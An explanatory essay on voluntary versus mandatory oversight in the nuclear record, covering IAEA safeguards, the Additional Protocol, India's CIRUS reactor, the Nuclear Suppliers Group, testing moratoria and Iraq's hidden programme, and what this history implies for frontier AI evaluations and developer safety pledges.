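# Mandatory and voluntary oversight: the nuclear record and what it implies for AI

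## What is the difference between voluntary and mandatory oversight?

Oversight of a dangerous technology is the set of promises, rules and checks that limit what people may do with it. Since the 1950s, nuclear oversight has included treaties between states, national licences, inspections that a government can refuse, and schemes that the industry set up for itself. Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer, and AI developers have written many of their own rules. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian uses but can also be used for weapons or to cause other grave harm. People who work on AI policy therefore often look to the nuclear record for guidance.

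A voluntary commitment is a promise about conduct that no law or treaty requires anyone to make or keep. A mandatory rule is a duty in law, licence or treaty, and breaching it is unlawful whether or not anyone enforces it. Real arrangements often mix the two. The Additional Protocol, for example, is an optional agreement that gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country and wider access to it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six governance arrangements, calls the protocol voluntary, while an IAEA fact sheet describes it as legally binding once in force. Both are right, because Rost is referring to the decision to join and the IAEA to the obligations that follow.

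The words "voluntary" and "mandatory" bundle together five separate questions:

1. May a party decline to join, or leave later?
2. Is the text legally binding on those who have joined?
3. Does an outsider check? Verification means checking by someone other than the party concerned that the party is keeping its commitment.
4. Are the results public?
5. What follows a breach? Enforcement means the consequences, such as a fine, a lost licence or sanctions.

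Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, a treaty can ban a weapon without providing any inspectors, and an industry body can inspect its members strictly even though no law requires it to.

### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear oversight deals with three dangers, all of which can arise at a single pool of spent fuel beside a reactor. Nuclear safety concerns accidents, such as the fuel overheating because its cooling fails. Nuclear security concerns theft and sabotage, such as intruders stealing the fuel or blowing up the pool. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons, as a government could by secretly using the plutonium in its spent fuel to make a bomb.

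A plant and its government are on the same side against theft of nuclear material, but in a diversion the government itself is the suspect, so its own regulator can hardly be the one to clear it. Safeguards therefore need inspectors from outside the country, while safety and physical protection have stayed mainly with national authorities. Rost finds this division of labour clearer here than in any other arrangement in the comparison.

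The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the international half. It had 181 member states in December 2025 and has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). It runs safeguards and sets nuclear safety standards, but its powers over the two differ. Under its statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the safety standards apply to the agency's own operations and to projects that it assists. They reach the rest of a state's nuclear activities only at the state's request. On security the statute is thinner still. The agency must protect material in its own stores against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and governments have no matching duty for theirs. (A separate convention on physical protection came later.)

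Under the statute, safeguards are also largely something a state asks for. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty), which took effect on 5 March 1970, made them mandatory for most of the world. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear material. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five members that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

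The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an example of national oversight. It licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, about 94 of which are operating, and sets the safety and security rules that their operators must meet. Its inspectors check how companies run the plants, but do not monitor whether the United States builds nuclear weapons.

### Frontier AI, evaluations and safety frameworks

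Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In policy debates, the term also implies potential danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes frontier models as ones whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections against misuse work. Testers might check whether a model can carry out a computer attack that normally requires a professional with ten years of experience.

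A safety framework is a developer's published statement of the risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Rost examines three such frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

AI developers tend to use "safety" for accidents, model theft and deliberate misuse alike, which makes it easy to draw a lesson from the wrong part of the nuclear record. Evaluations also differ from nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. As Rost points out, an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

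### Three arrangements compared

A company's pledge, a reactor licence and the Additional Protocol give very different answers to the five questions.

| Question | AI company's public pledge | US reactor licence | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a party decline? | Yes, and it may rewrite the pledge later | Not if it wants to run a reactor | Yes |
| Is the text binding? | No | Yes | Yes, once in force |
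| Does an outsider check? | Only if the company allows it | Yes, the NRC | Yes, the IAEA |
| Are the results public? | As far as the company chooses | Mostly, apart from security details | Mostly not, apart from general conclusions |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism and lost trust | Fines, orders, loss of the licence | A report to the UN Security Council, possibly sanctions |

Suppose an AI company announces that it will test each new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons and hold back any model that exceeds a stated limit. No one required the company to promise this. Rost found that developers who make such commitments define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves, and that no outside body can demand a justification or impose consequences when they change the terms.

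Some outside checking still happens. Some developers have given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, access to their models before release. But the institute has no legal right to this access, and a developer can withdraw it at any time. Binding rules have begun to appear alongside the pledges. California requires developers of frontier models to report certain incidents, though Rost notes that the law gives the state no authority over the decision to release a model.

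A reactor licence is at the other extreme, though companies can still choose whether to build a reactor. A company that wants to operate a civilian reactor in the United States must hold an NRC licence and comply with its conditions. The NRC stations inspectors at the plants and publishes most of their findings, withholding details that would help an attacker. If an operator breaks the rules, the commission can fine it, order it to shut the plant down or revoke the licence. Oversight still depends a good deal on the operator, because inspectors see only a sample of the work and the company does most of the testing and record-keeping itself.

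The Additional Protocol is harder to classify as voluntary or mandatory. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, inspectors may routinely visit only the sites and materials that a state has declared. NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, says this limit made it easy for Iraq and North Korea to get around the system. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that the annual inspections had almost entirely missed. The IAEA's members adopted a model text for the protocol in 1997 (Congressional Research Service, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). A state that brings the protocol into force must give information about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste. It must also open any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice and let inspectors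 take environmental samples elsewhere.

A state may refuse an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's General Conference affirmed in 2023 that concluding one is a state's "sovereign decision", but that a protocol in force is a legal obligation. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, quotes that resolution and Russia's position that every state should have a protocol but nobody may impose one. At the end of June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force had no Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

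Saudi Arabia, for example, currently accepts ordinary safeguards but has not signed the protocol. Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* reported that the agency's board approved an inspection text in November 2026 for a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal, and that the text allows short-notice visits only at declared sites. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, called the arrangement very satisfactory. Saudi Arabia breaks no rule by staying outside the protocol, but without it inspectors have no right to make short-notice visits to undeclared sites.

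A state can sign an additional protocol without being bound by it. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998 but was not bound by it until January 2009, according to the IAEA's state-by-state list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Iran signed in December 2003 and has never brought its protocol into force. It applied the terms provisionally from January 2016, under a nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021 as that deal broke down.

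Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, by contrast, is in force. In June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The Director General responded in a September statement to the agency's board that national law cannot create obligations for the IAEA and that the agreement still applied (IAEA, 2025). He was right about the law, but a state can refuse to carry out a duty that still binds it, and his argument did not by itself get inspectors into any facility.

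Enforcement after a breach depends heavily on other governments. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials supplied, and the agency can suspend a persistent violator from membership privileges. Stronger sanctions have to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

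A state can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. An American power company can leave oversight only by giving up its reactor.

Safeguards are much more private than most outsiders expect. The agency's 1968 rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbid it to publish what it learns through safeguards, except for summary lists that the board releases and anything else the states concerned agree to make public. Under the later standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency gives inspection results to the inspected state. The public gets mainly a yearly statement of general conclusions. This is partly because inspectors see industrial secrets, which the rules oblige them to protect.

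### The claim about AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of the works on domestic safety treat agencies like the NRC as possible blueprints and call for a single external body with a clear mandate. The works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" express more doubt, because software is harder to track than uranium and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

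One argument based on this comparison is that voluntary measures failed in nuclear governance, so evaluations of frontier AI should be mandatory and transparent from the start. Even if the historical claim is true, the recommendation may not follow from it.

The claim addresses only some of the five questions. "Mandatory" covers the first two, whether a developer may stay out and whether the text binds it, and "transparent" covers the fourth. The claim doesn't cover who does the checking or what happens to a developer that breaks the rules. A law that made each company test its own models and post the scores on its website would satisfy the claim, even though it provided for neither an independent tester nor a penalty.

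The nuclear record only partly supports the recommendation. Safeguards combine binding duties and outside inspectors with a great deal of confidentiality, so whatever they have achieved came without much transparency. They also did not begin in their strongest form. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force 13 years after the IAEA was founded, and it took another 27 years for the Additional Protocol to exist even as a model text. Acting "from the start" would mean doing better than nuclear governance did, and the case for it has to rest on the harm the delays caused.

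The historical half of the claim requires evidence both that voluntary promises were broken and that binding rules did better against similar dangers. Any voluntary scheme that held counts against the claim, as does any binding rule that a state or company ignored without consequence. Hatz, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, adds that history offers no direct counterfactuals, a difficulty that more cases cannot remove. Nobody can rerun the 1960s without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see how many countries would have built the bomb.

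## Did nuclear promises hold when nobody could check them?

The best-known broken promise in nuclear trade, if India did break it, concerns a research reactor at Trombay, outside Bombay. In April 1956 Canada agreed to build India a copy of its NRX reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme for Asia. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The reactor, named CIRUS after the countries involved, started up in July 1960.

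A reactor like this turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract from the spent fuel for use in a bomb. The two governments addressed that danger only with a brief pledge that India would use the reactor for peaceful purposes, according to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of their agreement. They also agreed to settle the fuel arrangements before the reactor was ready to run. Nobody had a right to inspect the reactor, partly because the IAEA did not yet exist, as Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime*, a history of nuclear export controls. Canada had also given little thought to the risk. Rubinoff (2002) writes in *Canada's Re-engagement with India* that the cabinet barely discussed the offer before approving it, and assumed that two countries opposed to nuclear weapons would end up with similar policies.

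Once India had signed, its promise was binding. What the agreement lacked was a way to check, and a definition of "peaceful".

### The letter of February 1960

Canada and India left the fuel question until the reactor was nearly finished. On 6 February 1960 Canada's High Commissioner in New Delhi set out terms in a letter to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Harry Williamson, a diplomat at the Canadian embassy in Washington, later showed the letter to an American colleague but would not let him keep a copy. The American noted down its six points in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960):

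1. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements.
2. The parties would give special consideration to using Indian fuel elements in the reactor.
3. India would use Canadian material, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes.
4. India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year.
5. Canada could ask for a joint audit, and the two countries would then write the report together.
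6. Audits would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel.

The drafters conceded in the letter that nobody could carry out an audit limited in this way. Canadian and Indian fuel would sit in the same reactor, and nobody could tell which fuel had produced which plutonium. Suppose a core of half Canadian and half Indian fuel made ten kilograms of plutonium. India could attribute any five of them to its own uranium, and no measurement could prove otherwise. India could instead offer to sell Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair market price.

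The American told Williamson he thought the letter meant Canada had no safeguards. He did not see how Canada could argue for strong inspections at the IAEA and then give them up in a private deal. He expected that other suppliers would soften their own terms if they found out, and that American manufacturers would then press Washington to do the same.

Williamson agreed with much of this, off the record. He said Canada had become so entangled in the project that it had to take the best terms it could get. Three days later he defended the deal. He said the 1956 agreement contained no safeguards, so Canada could not add them later. Without a deal, India would have finished the reactor alone and filled it with Indian fuel, and if it then failed, Canada's reputation would have suffered. The American replied that when his government found such a gap in an old agreement, it tried to close it in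 the next one.

Both governments wanted to keep the letter quiet, and the secrecy excluded the people most likely to object. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, had even wanted to keep the arrangement from his own government. Williamson could not say whether Canada's ambassador to the IAEA talks, a determined advocate of safeguards, knew about it.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

By 1970 both suppliers suspected that India might build an explosive and call it peaceful. The State Department (1970) referred its embassy in Delhi to the heavy-water contract, which allowed India to use the water only for research into atomic energy and its use "for peaceful purposes". Late that year the United States told India that an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium would not count as peaceful, whatever its purpose. Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop weapons but had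 wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*.

In March 1972, Canadian officials told American diplomats that statistics on India's plutonium production had dried up about 18 months earlier, according to cables described in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister, wrote to Indira Gandhi that a nuclear explosive would force Canada to reassess its cooperation. She called the concern "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. Trudeau's letter and the American note recorded how the suppliers interpreted the agreements, but did not change the terms India had signed.

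India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert at 8 am on 18 May 1974. Two hours later its foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, called in the American chargé d'affaires, David Schneider. Schneider reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh described the explosion as an experiment to keep India abreast of uses such as mining and earth-moving, and insisted that India still opposed any military use. Schneider replied that his government did not think anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group* soon concluded that the plutonium had "almost certainly" come from the CIRUS reactor.

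India's argument was stronger than its critics usually admit. The agreements did not mention explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union had both spent years working on nuclear explosions for excavation and gas extraction, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself promised non-nuclear members a share in any benefits from peaceful explosions. India had also been open about its position. Kumar (2020) recounts in *NPT@50* that Indian negotiators fought for a right to peaceful explosions during the treaty talks, and that India then refused to sign. Schneider (1974) reviewed Indian officials' public statements about their plans in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the same day, and found no deception.

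India also argued that the uranium was not Canadian. Accounts of the fuel differ. Cirincione (2006), in *Oh Canada!*, says Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first load, while the 1960 letter provided for Canadian and Indian elements. The letter's drafters had already admitted that no audit could settle the matter. But this defence helped India only against the 1960 terms, because the 1956 promise covered the reactor as well as the fuel.

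Rubinoff holds that India broke no agreement with Canada, while Cirincione writes that it cheated. Rubinoff's view fits the agreement's wording better, but it is hard to believe that the explosion was mainly meant for earth-moving, because the Indian government told parliament in 1998 that in 1974 "we demonstrated our nuclear capability". In *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of India's nuclear programme, Sarkar (2022) argues that its leaders deliberately kept the line between civilian and military technology blurred, partly to get round foreign controls.

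Inspectors would have been of only limited help to Canada. Even if they had weighed every gram of plutonium, they could not have ruled on whether the explosion was peaceful. They could have given warning, though, and Canada had little. In June 1974 Canadian officials guessed that India held between 50 and 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, and the official who made the estimate thought it might be considerably more, the American embassy in Ottawa told the State Department (1974). A simple bomb needs perhaps 5 to 8 kilograms. Some Canadians who had visited the sites as inspectors did know that fuel bundles had been removed from a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan after unusually short use, which is how an operator gets plutonium suited to weapons.

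In response, Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, suspended nuclear shipments and cooperation with India within four days, and Canada stopped most other aid apart from food and fertiliser. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016), a reprint of a 1996 campaign report, describes the stricter policy that followed in December, which required every buyer to give a binding assurance that it would not make nuclear explosives, even for peaceful purposes. Two years of talks failed because India would accept safeguards only on the two Rajasthan reactors, and Canada ended cooperation in May 1976. The Soviet Union stepped in as a supplier. India kept the plutonium and the reactor, which ran until 2010.

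In Pakistan, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto dismissed Gandhi's assurances in a letter that Dawn printed that June. He wrote that the question was one of capabilities as well as intentions.

### The suppliers organise

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, responded to the test by bringing the main exporters together in secret. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed guidelines in 1975 and published them through the IAEA in 1978. Before a member sold anything on a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment and materials, the buyer's government had to accept IAEA safeguards on it and promise not to use it for any nuclear explosion. The word "any" closed the gap that India had used. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

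The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) explains that the guidelines had no force in international law and that each government applied them as it saw fit. Sellers voluntarily agreed to impose binding terms on buyers.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules left a large gap, because a buyer could place an imported reactor under safeguards and run a second one, built at home, without any. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to close the gap with full-scope safeguards, under which a country opens all its nuclear facilities and material to the IAEA before it can import anything significant. France refused. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did not want to look like a member of a cartel working against poorer countries. Kissinger had won France over by promising that the group would decide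 by consensus, so France's refusal blocked the proposal. After meeting in September 1977, the members did not meet again until March 1991.

In 1978 the US Congress went ahead alone with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a legal condition of significant American nuclear exports to countries without recognised nuclear weapons. The first hard case was India again, where an American-built power station at Tarapur depended on American fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license new shipments in 1980 because India would not accept full-scope safeguards. President Carter overrode the commission, and the Senate fell two votes short of stopping him. In 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead. The Act was binding law and an independent regulator applied it, but the president could waive the condition and foreign suppliers did not have to impose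 it.

The suppliers agreed to require full-scope safeguards in 1992, 18 years after the Indian test, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme and as France was joining the treaty. Most members already demanded these safeguards under national policy, so the group's decision mainly put members on the same terms. The rule remained voluntary, and the members could relax it. According to Stewart, a Russian plan to supply India with enriched uranium and a power plant was already raising complaints in 1994. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule altogether.

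### The Khan network

The suppliers had drawn up their list with complete plants and specialised equipment in mind, but A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, bought parts. He had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to URENCO, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. In 1974 he gave Pakistan URENCO's designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run its enrichment programme and bought the parts through URENCO's own suppliers.

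Much of what Pakistan's centrifuge programme needed had ordinary uses. Inverters, for example, control the speed of electric motors in lifts and factories, and a high-frequency type can also drive a centrifuge. Inverters were not on the trigger list. Stewart's archival work shows that Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking them. Pakistan already had working centrifuges by the time Britain put inverters under export control in 1978 and began asking other governments, one at a time, to do the same.

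Stewart blames much of the delay on the group's failure to meet. Members had raised dual-use goods in the 1970s without seriously discussing them, and after 1977 they had no forum for doing so. But a meeting might not have produced controls quickly. British trade officials disliked the idea of controls, since a rule broad enough to catch Khan would also restrict a great deal of innocent trade. Britain also avoided the group because it did not want the Soviet Union to exploit a quarrel with Pakistan. Pressure worked better when suppliers faced a single large sale. In 1977, after heavy American lobbying, France dropped its plan to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium.

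From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold nuclear technology as well as buying it, and their customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted controls on dual-use goods in 1992, but the network could avoid them by working through countries outside the group. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, and middlemen shipped them through Dubai. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan were all outside the group. In October 2003 Western governments had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found the Malaysian parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon the next day.

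The failure was only partly due to the guidelines being voluntary. They left gaps, and non-members had no reason to feel bound by them. But Iran and Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged them to declare the nuclear material they acquired, and both concealed it. Khan's trade got past both the binding and the voluntary rules largely because nobody was checking small workshops and freight forwarders.

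On 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council dealt with the gap in membership by unanimously passing Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. President George W. Bush had called for a resolution in September 2003, a few weeks before the seizure of the *BBC China*, and Khan's exposure made the need obvious. Under the resolution, states must not help private groups or individuals obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such trade and control exports, borders and sensitive materials.

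Pakistan, then on the council, voted for the resolution, which turned some of what the suppliers had asked of one another into a duty for every state. A committee collects reports from governments and helps to arrange assistance, but it cannot inspect or punish, and the resolution leaves each state to judge which controls are "appropriate" and "effective". Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

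### Promises not to test

States have also made promises about their own weapons. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year once talks on a ban began that October, and Britain joined him. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped too. None of the three countries signed anything. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had said that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

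The pause in testing lasted nearly three years. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. More than 50 tests followed that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of that first explosion but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The two countries carried out more than 170 tests in 1962, a record.

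The end of the moratorium was clear without inspectors, because large explosions in the atmosphere produce detectable fallout and pressure waves, and Moscow had announced its decision anyway. The moratorium was weak because a party could leave it so easily. A test series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union could prepare while the pause still held and then start testing almost without notice.

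As with CIRUS, the moratorium's terms were open to interpretation. In 1960 and 1961 scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, secretly ran a few dozen safety experiments in which fission released no more energy than a few pounds of explosive. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests. The Soviet government probably would not have agreed, but it had no way of finding out about the experiments.

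The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was narrower than the moratorium and much more durable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned their own nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell a small test from an earthquake. A party must give three months' notice before withdrawing.

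The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested above ground since they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. France and China did not sign, and they continued testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The arms race hardly slowed, because the signatories moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. The treaty's success is some evidence in favor of binding rules, but it also owes a good deal to the choice of what to ban. The treaty prohibited the explosions that each side could detect from its own territory and allowed underground tests, which neither could detect that way.

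The testing moratoria of the 1990s are the best evidence for voluntary restraint. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 but can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. At the start of 2026, nine of those ratifications were missing. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

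The treaty's full ban therefore does not yet bind any country, but by then those five countries had gone about 30 years or more without a confirmed test. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, then announced their own moratoria and kept to them. Only North Korea has tested this century, six times between 2006 and 2017.

These promises are monitored, however. The organisation preparing for the treaty runs about 300 stations that detect shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles, and they picked up all six North Korean tests. The American pause also began as a legal requirement, a nine-month moratorium that Congress imposed in 1992 and later presidents chose to extend. The United States also gave up less by stopping than a country new to nuclear weapons would have, because it had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its existing designs with computer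 models and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction.

### The withdrawals of 1991

A purer case of unverified restraint began on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, roughly 2,000 weapons, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He acted without a treaty because he feared that the Soviet Union might break up with thousands of such weapons scattered across its republics. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin renewed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

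By that summer the American weapons were back in the United States, and the Soviet weapons in the other republics had been moved to Russia. A treaty would hardly have been ready to sign so soon. Outside estimates put Russia's stock of short-range warheads at between 1,000 and 2,000 in recent years, down from well over 10,000 in 1991. This was one of the largest cuts in nuclear weapons ever made, and neither side was legally required to make it.

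Those estimates can't be checked, because the pledges included no inspections and no exchange of detailed figures. Nobody outside Russia knows how many warheads it destroyed. American officials have complained since the 2000s that Russia never finished eliminating its ground forces' warheads. Russia disputes this but has not opened its storage sites. In 2023 it announced that it had moved short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus, from which it had withdrawn such weapons in 1992. The pledges held best while both governments wanted the weapons under firmer control, as they did in 1991.

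### Testing and warheads after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the limits. So for the treaty's last three years, Russia treated the central limits as something close to a voluntary promise.

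Vladimir Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to the limits for another year. On the day the limits expired, Donald Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament the following week that Russia would not exceed the old limits as long as the United States did not. Participants at a Washington roundtable that month thought the world might be entering unknown territory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

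The SALT II treaty of 1979 is a partial precedent. It never entered into force, but the two superpowers broadly observed its limits until the United States deliberately exceeded them in 1986. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines then, and still can, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors used to check that in person under New START.

The testing moratoria still held when New START expired, though they were under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that the plans did not involve nuclear explosions, and Putin told his officials to draft proposals for possible Russian tests.

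In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret low-yield test in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the test-ban organisation said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. He added that the stations can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so a much smaller one could have gone undetected.

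## Why did nuclear inspections miss secret programmes?

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Unlike India, which had let nobody inspect the CIRUS reactor, Iraq had a binding duty to accept inspectors and received them regularly. The inspectors still did not notice the secret bomb programme that Iraq ran for most of the 1980s. They were checking whether declared material was still in place, and Iraq had built the programme almost entirely out of things it had not declared.

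### Counting what a state declares

Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a state first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. It also shares the design of each plant, so that the agency can work out where material might leave and which points to watch. The operator then keeps accounts of the material and takes stock at intervals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the resulting itemised list, which gives the material's type, quantity, location and form (pellets, powder or gas, for example), and any changes since the previous report.

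Inspectors compare the list with the stock. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation and send a few small samples to a laboratory. They also put seals on containers and leave cameras running. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure it again. Finally, they check that the opening stock, plus what arrived, minus what left, equals the stock on hand.

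The balance is never exact, because every measurement has some error. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, so the accounts alone could not show whether someone had taken enough for several bombs. The agency therefore also relies heavily on cameras and continuous monitoring at large plants of this kind.

The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent of the isotope uranium-235) to contain 25 kilograms of that isotope. These figures allow for some waste in manufacturing, but they are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The agency aims to detect the loss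 of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

### What a random check can find

Suppose a state has declared 100 cans, each holding 1.6 kilograms of plutonium, and has secretly emptied five of them. It now has 8 kilograms, one significant quantity. The inspectors do not have time to measure every can, so they choose 20 at random. The simplest way to find their chance of success is to work out the chance that they miss all five empty cans, which happens only if all five are among the 80 they leave alone:

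80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The check therefore has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five empty cans. If the inspectors choose 45 cans, they catch the theft about 95 per cent of the time.

Planners decide what risk of missing a theft they will accept, then calculate how many items to check. A standard approximation is n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where n is the number of items to check, N is the total number of items, d is the number a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity, and β is the accepted risk. If there are 100 cans, a thief would have to empty five, and the accepted risk is 5 per cent, the formula gives 45 checks.

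A more careful thief could instead take 80 grams from each can, which also adds up to 8 kilograms. Each can would then be only 5 per cent short, which a quick radiation reading might not reveal. Inspectors therefore check many items roughly and a few very precisely.

These checks cannot find a site that the state has not declared, because inspectors sample only from the declared cans. They could measure all 100 cans, find every one full, and truthfully report that no declared plutonium was missing, even while the state was making more in a building across the road.

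### What inspectors found in Iraq

Inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, and found it in order. In other buildings at the centre, Iraqi scientists were secretly developing calutrons, large machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and later dropped them as inefficient, so few people expected anyone to try them again. Iraq was installing them at a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a second plant at Ash Sharqat.

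After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 inspectors followed up American intelligence about equipment at a military base near Fallujah. They photographed trucks carrying calutron parts out while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within about ten days. That September inspectors found bomb-design documents in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give them up, Iraqi guards kept them in a car park for four days. Inspectors also uncovered work on centrifuges and a few grams of plutonium that Iraq had secretly separated at Tuwaitha itself. The programme had employed thousands of people, though it had not yet made enough material for a weapon.

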